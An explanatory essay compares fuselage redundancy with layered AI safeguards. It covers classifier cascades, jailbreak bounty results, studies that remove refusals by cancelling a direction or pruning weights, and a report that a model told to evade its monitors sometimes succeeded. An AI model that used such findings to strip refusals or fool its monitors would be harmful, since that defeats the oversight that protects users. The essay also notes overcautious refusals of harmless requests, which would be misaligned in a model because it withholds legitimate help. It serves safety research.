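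Each added check stops fewer harmful cases than the one before it but raises nearly as many false alarms. Of every 1,000 harmful cases, the first check stops 900, the second stops 90 of the remaining 100, the third stops 9 and a fourth would stop 0.9. Each check also wrongly flags almost another 1 per cent of harmless cases. Adding a stringer to an aircraft also adds weight every time, but each stringer of the same size adds about the same strength.

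### Three fuselages and three safety designs

A model with no outside checks resembles a monocoque, whose skin both forms the body and carries the loads. The same network has to answer questions and refuse the dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model, one without classifiers, on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past safeguards. It refused only 14 per cent of them.

Better training can thicken this skin. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different tests. However, more training of a similar kind may not add a second load path. Dung and Mai argue, in a theoretical analysis, that the cheapest training methods share almost all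 of their failure modes.

A semi-monocoque fuselage corresponds to a trained model with outside checks, where the skin is the model's own refusals and the stringers are the checks. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. About one in twenty of the attacks that got past the model therefore also got past the classifiers. Without the classifiers, the rate would return to 86 per cent, because the model's refusals can't stop the attacks that the classifiers had been blocking, just as the skin can't carry the load of all the stringers.

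The counterpart of a geodesic fuselage would be many overlapping checks with no main one. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because each member of the Wellington's lattice held the ones that crossed it in place, whereas most safety checks don't support one another. One exception is the input classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained partly to block attempts to get around their output classifier.

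A stack of unconnected checks can also make an AI agent less useful. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of defences for agents that use outside tools, cites an evaluation in which one full stack raised the false-alarm rate to 21.6 per cent and cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 93.5 per cent to 78.4 per cent.

### Anthropic's classifiers

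The design that Anthropic published in 2025 had an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models trained further for this one task. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language, and had another model generate example requests and answers from it. Anthropic then varied the examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known jailbreaks. The output classifier scored each answer token by token as it appeared, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

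Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would have given. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing. It blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreaks in automated tests, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computing than a model without it. The small rise in refusals was therefore measured on a different version from the one people attacked for 3,000 hours. Anthropic says someone found a universal jailbreak in a later bounty programme.

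Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This made it harder to hide a harmful meaning that is clear only from the two together, but it used 50% more compute.

To reduce computing costs, they then arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A classifier that needs little computation examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations that the model has already produced. For one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

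Attackers tried to break all four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
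| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large saving is convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running one of its large models. The evidence that this system is also the hardest to break is weaker, because few vulnerabilities were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none at that rate.

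Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025 to 0.05 per cent. In the newer paper's own comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, so the fall was about a third. The cascade without a probe had an even lower rate.

### When a second check does not add a second load path

In the example with three overlapping checks, any one of them could block a request. In a cascade, the second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Two independent stages that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests would together miss 19 per cent. If each stage also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests, the cascade would block only 0.01 per cent of them.

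Developers therefore set the first stage to miss few harmful requests, even if it flags many harmless ones. Suppose it misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, while the second stage misses 10 per cent and flags 1 per cent. Together they miss 10.9 per cent of harmful requests and block 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The miss rate is slightly worse than the second stage's alone, but the expensive second stage runs on only about a tenth of the traffic.

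A cascade of this kind is a single load path with two links. If the first stage stops flagging anything, the second stage never runs. The first stage can also overload the second by flagging too much. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so if it began to flag everything, the second stage would have about 18 times as much work.

Anthropic's final system does include something close to load sharing. When the probe flags an exchange, the classifier examines it too, and the system combines their scores:

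final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The weights set each part's share, much as stiffness does in a fuselage. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel.

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score reaches 1. If a fault leaves the classifier's score stuck at zero, the probe's score has to reach 1.82 to trigger a block. Unlike the members beside a broken stringer, the probe does not make up for the lost classifier, so the system misses more cases until someone notices the fault and changes the formula.

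### Google's probes and OpenAI's layers

Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs lets the probe classify clear cases by itself, as harmful or harmless, and sends the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of the total, to a language model. In their tests, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. A similar cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as having the language model check everything.

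OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-6 Astra for hacking combine trained refusals, classifiers that run while the model works, and later analysis of usage. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests. It also monitors the model itself for unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls training the "primary lever" against such actions and describes monitoring as an additional layer that comes at "significant compute cost".

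All three companies have built something like a semi-monocoque, with a trained model and several kinds of check around it. The parts differ in function and in how much compute they use. An airliner's skin and stringers are made of similar metal and weigh about the same for a given strength, but a probe can use thousands of times less compute than a language model that does nearly the same job.

### An opponent looks for the weak point

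A crack in a fuselage follows the stress in the metal, whereas people who attack AI systems try one safety check after another until they find the weakest, and learn from attacks on other systems. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks designed for a layered defence often succeeded where ordinary attacks failed.

An average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Suppose the three overlapping checks miss 0.1 per cent of attempts, and an attacker keeps trying new wordings, each with an independent chance of success. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. A single check that misses 10 per cent would give the attacker about the same chance after only ten attempts. The attacker can still get through the extra layers, but needs about a hundred times as many attempts,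 which gives the developer more time to notice and close the account.

For this reason, it makes sense to measure attackers' effort rather than average miss rates. In Anthropic's tests, the four universal jailbreaks against the older design took an average of 27 hours, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures still depend on who is attacking. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade that got fully detailed answers to every question, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme, using automated tools, did find universal ones.

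Attackers also learn from the defence's responses. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for having hidden one set of safeguards in its model Claude Fable 5 from users. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It decided that users should know about them anyway. Aircraft designers do not have to make this choice, because publishing the design of a tear strap does not affect how a crack grows.

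The opponent may even be the model itself. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors during testing, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which some of the monitors read. So one of the outside layers had become less reliable even though training had improved the model's behaviour, whereas strengthening a fuselage's skin does not loosen its stringers.

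### One strong layer or several weak ones?

OscarD (2025), in the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a capable opponent may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, just as no amount of consumer security software will keep out a state's hackers. More layers also make a system harder to understand as a whole. The same money might then be better spent on one very secure layer.

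The commenter zeshen replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one sometimes fails, and that they do not treat layering as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so money spent on one layer is not available for another.

Both points are right, but they can conflict. Suppose the same money buys either one check that misses 1 per cent of attacks or three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent. Together, the three checks miss only 0.1 per cent of attacks by ordinary attackers, a tenth as many as the single check. But suppose some attackers can beat all three every time, while the single check still stops 99 per cent of their attempts. If they make up more than about 0.9 per cent of attackers, the single check is better overall.

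The share of experts matters more than the exact miss rates, and developers seldom know that share. OscarD accepts that layers can still be valuable if their weaknesses differ, even when each one only delays an attacker. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise recommends checks that use different observations and models and have separate authority to act, rather than copies of one check.

### One flaw in every copy

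Every user of a model normally gets the same weights and the same filters, so a wording that gets past them in one conversation will probably work in millions of others on the same day. The A321neo coating defect was also a shared flaw, but it would have taken years to become dangerous. Aircraft of the same type also age differently, so damage found on the one with the most flights can show early what will happen to the rest.

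Software is easier to repair, though, because a developer can fix every copy almost at once. After the 128-token error, Anthropic had to correct a program, whereas airlines had to replace skin on one 737 after another. But until someone discovers the flaw, running more copies of the same filter does not make the system safer.

### No known limit load

An aircraft designer can look up the gusts and manoeuvres a fuselage must withstand. No one has an equivalent list for AI systems, and a check can do well in every test its developer thought of but fail on a kind of input the developer didn't test.

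Kramár and colleagues measured such a failure. They trained most of their probes on requests of fewer than 10,000 tokens, then tested them on attacks hidden in long stretches of computer code, often close to a million tokens. The table gives results for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they asked to classify the same requests.

| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged |
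|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same design, also trained on long requests | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of text | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe failed because a few suspicious tokens hardly change the average of a million. Training on long requests solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. A probe that looks for the most suspicious stretch did nearly as well without that training. It still missed 42 per cent of attacks that another AI system had rewritten as stories, so handling long requests did not make it safe against other unfamiliar inputs.

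When the load is uncertain, an engineer can add a margin. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, whose knowledge of biology could help someone develop a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with almost all biology requests blocked, including many that were very likely harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which answered them instead. In August 2026 a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent, though Fable 5 still does not handle professional work in fields such as virology.

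Safety margin in an aircraft adds weight, which the manufacturer can calculate, while margin around a classifier blocks some of the help that students, doctors and researchers wanted. Developers accept more missed attacks to limit this loss. When Kramár and colleagues chose the settings for their probes, they weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the miss rate.

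An aircraft's factor of safety also has a definite meaning, because a test rig can apply 1.5 times limit load. Anthropic can widen or narrow its safety margin and count the harmless requests it blocks, but it can't state the margin as a multiple of the worst attack, because nobody knows what the worst attack is.

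## Is safe behaviour inside a trained network spread out or concentrated?

A model's trained refusals might depend on many parts that can stand in for one another, or on only a few. Researchers have tested this by disabling parts of a network to see whether the model still refuses, much as Boeing cut through fuselage panels to see whether they held.

### How a network carries a refusal

For each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, its activations. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights (also called parameters). It passes through a few dozen layers, and each layer adds something to it:

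new activations = old activations + the layer's contribution

Inside a layer, units called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Smaller units called neurons then respond to patterns in the list. After the last layer, the network turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

A direction is a particular combination of these numbers, such as a small rise in the 12th and a large fall in the 300th, just as north-east is a combination of north and east. Researchers can measure how far the activations lie along a direction, and they can strengthen or cancel the part of the activations that lies along it.

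Every layer in the network adds to the same list of numbers, so hundreds of attention heads and neurons can contribute to one direction. A refusal may therefore come from many parts and still depend on a single signal, just as dozens of stringers could pass their load through one fitting.

### The findings of 2024

Three studies from 2024 found that safety was concentrated, each in a different sense. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared the activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and picked out one direction in those activations. Cancelling that direction removed most of the models' refusals on 100 harmful test requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Strengthening it made the models refuse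 harmless requests, including one model that declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

Some models had a partial second path. In a separate test, Llama-2 70B without the direction gave harmful answers to 62.9 per cent of requests, but to 4.4 per cent when given its standard written instructions, which include safety guidelines. For Qwen 72B, whose instructions are much less detailed, the figures were 79.2 per cent without them and 78.0 per cent with them. Arditi and colleagues say the wording of the instructions does not fully explain the difference. Anyone who runs an open model can remove its instructions, so this path is easily lost too.

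In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models for its importance to refusals and to ordinary tasks. About 3 per cent of the weights mattered mainly for refusals. Removing these weights raised the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-weight model answered from zero to over 90 per cent, while the model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent before.

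Ordinary further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Freezing nearly half of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, usually failed to prevent this. Wei and colleagues suggest that the new training opens routes around the original mechanism.

Safety was also concentrated at the start of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the same models before safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. The two versions differed most in the first few tokens. The chat version of Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases. Forcing the version without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. But if an answer had already begun harmfully,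 the safety-trained model continued it about half the time. Like a fuselage skin without tear straps, it had little to stop a failure once one had started.

Such concentration makes safety easy to lose, especially in open models, whose weights anyone can change. It also matters for other models, since Arditi and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the same refusal direction. But these results may not hold for every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats them as evidence only about the model families tested.

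### Networks that compensate for damage

Other research suggests that networks have a good deal of redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 statements about facts such as which sport someone played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from unrelated prompts. Often, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some late layers of neurons, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

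In the examples shown, most of the other attention layers hardly changed. Very few parts took over the lost work, much as the load from a broken stringer goes mainly to its neighbours.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in models of several families, using general text instead of a set of facts. They calculated the repair as

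self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Disabling a useful head sometimes even raised the score.

Part of the repair came from the network dividing its activations by their overall magnitude before calculating the final scores. Losing a head usually reduces that magnitude, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30 per cent of the repair. This is the closest a network comes to the way equilibrium shifts a lost load onto neighbouring stringers, because no part has to respond to the damage.

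They doubted that the rest had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. In their account, some components constantly work against others, and what looks like repair is the end of that opposition. They describe the contribution of a later component as

E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of an earlier component's signal, which is normally 1 and drops to 0 when the signal is gone. "Own" is what the later component contributes without that signal, and γ is the later component's fixed response to the signal. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight.

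Suppose an early component adds 5 points to the right answer's score, and a counterweight with γ = −2 and no contribution of its own subtracts 2, for a net effect of 3. If the early component fails, the counterweight's −2 disappears too, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The network seems to have repaired two-fifths of the damage, but no part has taken on extra work.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in a network.

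Whole layers oppose each other in a similar way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it added. A layer reverses less when the earlier one adds less, so disabling a layer probably also removes some of the opposition to it. The pattern develops during general training on text, before any safety training. It cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, compensates for lost heads without this pattern.

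GPT-2 small also has eight heads that earlier researchers identified as backups. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), these heads look unimportant when researchers disable one head at a time, and their importance becomes visible only after the three main heads are disabled. Ahmad and colleagues would call at least some such backups counterweights, since all seven GPT-2 heads that followed their rule were backups.

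Spare capacity could help against several kinds of failure, but a counterweight offsets only the loss of the signal it opposed.

### Does the compensation extend to refusals?

These experiments covered facts and ordinary word prediction. The evidence on refusals is thinner, and some of it conflicts. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, kept refusing after losing the attention heads most closely tied to safety, because the rest of the network compensated. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) concludes that current models rely too much on a small group of heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds that most heads contribute little to refusals. Some of the important heads help the model decline both dangerous requests and questions it cannot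 answer.

Differences in the models, or in how the researchers picked out the heads, may explain the disagreement. Refusals could also survive the loss of several heads and still depend on one direction, if redundant heads all feed that direction. Gemma-2-9B seems to be such a case. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied this model and two others, and found that safety refusals collapsed when they cancelled a single direction.

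*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small set of attention heads that weaken refusal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Disabling about 3 per cent of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent.

### Several directions are not several load paths

Later work has challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different method to search for directions in models of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found several independent directions, meaning that changing one does not alter the effects of the others. Two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because later layers may mix them.

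Wollschläger and colleagues count a direction as a refusal direction only if removing it makes the model answer harmful requests. If removing any one of several such directions is enough to stop refusals, the directions are more like links in a chain than parallel stringers, and having more of them would add points of failure rather than redundancy.

Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech and questions too incomplete to answer. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and only the style of refusal differed from one direction to another.

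With the safety direction cancelled, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Those refusals must depend at least partly on something else, but it does little for safety. A mechanism that responds to missing information will not stop a clear and complete request for help with a virus.

A more promising second path comes from the difference between recognising harm and refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the two. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this mark remains deep into a harmful answer. It shows up most clearly at special tokens, such as the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much less in the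 words of the answer.

The information needed for a late refusal is therefore still present, but nothing connects it to the output. Outside probes already use signals of this kind, and further training might connect them to the output inside the model.

### Training that spreads refusals

Qi and colleagues tried to extend Llama-2's safe behaviour further into its answers by training it on 256 extra examples, many of which show a harmful answer turning into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. The training cut the share of harmful answers that the model continued from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent when the answer was already five tokens long, and from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent when it was already 40 tokens long. The examples worked rather like tear straps, giving the model more points at which to stop.

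The protection was weaker against a jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string of text to the request. The jailbreak's success rate only halved, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. On a general helpfulness test, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages similarly deepens safe behaviour. Across three models, staged training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as standard training, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

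Other methods spread refusals across the network itself. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to a model's refusals. They switched these off during further training, along with a random 15 per cent of the others at each step, so the model had to learn to refuse without relying on any small group of neurons. After training, all the neurons worked normally again.

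They then counted how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered, both intact and with parts disabled. The table compares the original models with versions given ordinary extra safety training and versions given the distributed kind.

| Model and condition | Original | Ordinary extra safety training | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, intact | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main safety neurons disabled | 279 | 245 | 9 |
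| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal direction cancelled | 299 | 295 | 289 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, intact | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, main safety neurons disabled | 176 | 22 | 7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, refusal direction cancelled | 133 | 55 | 17 |

A model's safety score when intact is a poor guide to how safely it will behave when damaged. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B refused every harmful request while intact but answered 245 once its main safety neurons were disabled. With distributed training, it still refused them after two rounds in which the researchers disabled whichever neurons then mattered most. It also answered all the harmless requests in a separate test, so it was not simply refusing everything.

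However, switching neurons off explains only part of the improvement. Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with simpler versions of their method, including one that left every neuron on. These models answered between 21 and 38 harmful requests when damaged. Most of the fall from 279 to 9 therefore came from further training on the researchers' examples, and deliberately spreading out safe behaviour accounts for the last 12 to 29.

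Spreading out safe behaviour did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B when its refusal direction was removed, though it helped LLaMA-3.2-3B a great deal. A likely reason is that Qwen's newly trained neurons still feed the same direction, just as extra stringers in a fuselage add little if they all end at the fitting that breaks.

The method in *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) switches off the neurons that carry the most safety information and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. When other neurons take over, it switches those off too. The researchers report that attacks on three models almost never succeeded and that the models kept their accuracy on other tasks.

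In a large fraction of training steps, the change that would have improved safety conflicted with the change that would have improved performance on the model's main task. To maintain the model's accuracy in those steps, Gao and colleagues removed the conflicting part from one of the two changes, chosen at random.

Distributed training causes little measured loss of ability. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 73.6 to 80.7 per cent. Ordinary extra training raised it to 78.0 per cent, so most of the gain probably did not come from spreading safe behaviour through the network. SafeNeuron, an earlier method that freezes the main safety neurons so that others learn to refuse, lowered the score to 71.0 per cent.

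Unlike an extra stringer, which makes an aircraft heavier, this redundancy doesn't add parameters to the finished model or increase the compute needed to run it. But these are small models, and standard tests may miss drops in performance on more specialised tasks.

### Can parts with the same training be separate load paths?

Two structural members that share a fastener hole count as a single load path. The neurons in a network similarly share their training examples and any gaps in them. If no example covers a certain kind of harmful request, 8,000 additional neurons may all learn to let it through.

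Two parts therefore count as separate paths for a given failure if that failure leaves one of them working. Distributed training gives Qwen2.5-7B many paths when it loses neurons, but only one when it loses its refusal direction. If a request is unlike anything in the model's training, the number of neurons that learned to refuse may not matter.

Filtering the training data is a better candidate for a separate path because it doesn't depend on refusals. A model that has never learned how to make a virus more dangerous can reveal less when its refusals fail. In structural terms, filtering reduces the load instead of adding a part to carry it.

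*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The researchers filtered the training data to remove texts that could help someone make biological weapons, which took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by safeguards added later.

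A model that lacks the knowledge also cannot help legitimate users who need it, such as vaccine researchers. Filtering works better for some subjects than others. A developer can leave out specialist papers on dangerous viruses, but much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge.

Filtering also fails when the request itself contains the dangerous information, since the model can use it directly. For this case, *Deep Ignorance* recommends adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to process harmful material. Circuit breaking can respond to information that was missing from the model's training data. If someone removes the circuit breaking through further training, filtering still limits what the model can reveal.

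## Do separate safety checks fail independently?

Parts of one network learn from the same examples, so it is not surprising that they often fail together. A model and the classifier that guards it are at least separate programs, but the earlier figure of 0.1 per cent for three overlapping checks depends on separate checks failing independently.

Software engineers made the same assumption decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams separately write versions of each one. Researchers then worked out why the versions might fail together and tested whether they did. Their theory applies to AI safety checks with little change.

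### Why hard cases defeat several checks at once

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) assumed that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Two programs written separately can therefore both fail on the same hard input.

Suppose checks A and B both examine a harmful request x. Let a(x) be the chance that A misses it and b(x) the chance that B misses it. If nothing links the two checks except the difficulty of the request, the chance that both miss it is a(x) × b(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all harmful requests.

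The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives

joint miss rate = (average of a × average of b) + covariance of a and b

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses this form for one AI system that writes code and another that looks for flaws in it. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates gets only the first term. When the same requests are hard for both checks, the covariance is positive and the product underestimates how often both miss.

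Suppose 90 per cent of harmful requests are easy to catch and 10 per cent are hard.

| Requests | Share of total | Miss rate of each check | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If two checks that each miss 5.9 per cent of requests failed independently, both would miss the same request 0.35 per cent of the time. The true joint miss rate is 2.5 per cent, about seven times higher, and nearly all the requests that get past both checks are hard ones. A third check of the same kind would miss half of the remaining hard requests, so it would lower the rate only to 1.25 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent if all three failed independently. Hard requests make several checks more likely to fail together, much as multiple-site damage weakens neighbouring strips of metal.

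If both checks come from the same method, a(x) and b(x) are the same function, and the covariance is the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, and is zero only if every request is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. Although neither coin affects the other, both land tails 26 per cent of the time (the average of 16 and 36), rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent.

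Assuming that programs fail independently can lead to a very large error when the programs are reliable. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs would have to vote on each answer for the majority to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, if each program failed on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently. If some inputs were harder than others, with a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee invented but considered realistic, 17 would be needed.

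These are averages over all the programs, or checks, that a method might produce, and a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two finished programs may, by chance, fail on entirely different inputs. A developer can therefore use the theory to judge what to expect from building a second check in the same way as the first, but can learn how a particular pair behaves only by testing it.

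### When different methods do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs that teams write using deliberately different methods. Different inputs can then be hard to handle with each method, which can make the covariance negative.

Suppose each check still misses half of its hard requests and 1 per cent of the rest, but 10 per cent of requests are hard only for A and another 10 per cent are hard only for B. Each check misses 5.9 per cent on average, as before. The joint miss rate is now

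0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00108

or about 0.11 per cent, less than a third of what independence predicts. This is still overlapping rather than divided coverage, because each check catches 99 per cent of the requests that are hard for the other.

Littlewood and Miller found the best way to assign methods to programs in certain systems that work as long as one program works. Safety checks form such a system when any one of them can block a request. For majority votes among three programs, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule free of assumptions that nobody could verify in practice.

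Developers can also lose some of this advantage while improving their checks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. In the example with shared hard cases, suppose testing stops both checks from missing any easy cases. Each check's average miss rate falls from 5.9 to 5.0 per cent, but the joint rate stays at 2.5 per cent. Similarly, two teams that test their filters on the same public list of jailbreaks may improve each filter's score with little change in what gets past both.

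### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

N-version programming means having several teams write the same program. The Airbus A310 used it for the slats and flaps on its wings. The system continuously compared the outputs of two programs, and if they differed by too much, it disconnected and backup procedures took over.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed its own set of 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference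 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two of the 1,255, eight programs failed together.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the students' having the same teachers could not alone explain the faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its results. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

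About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

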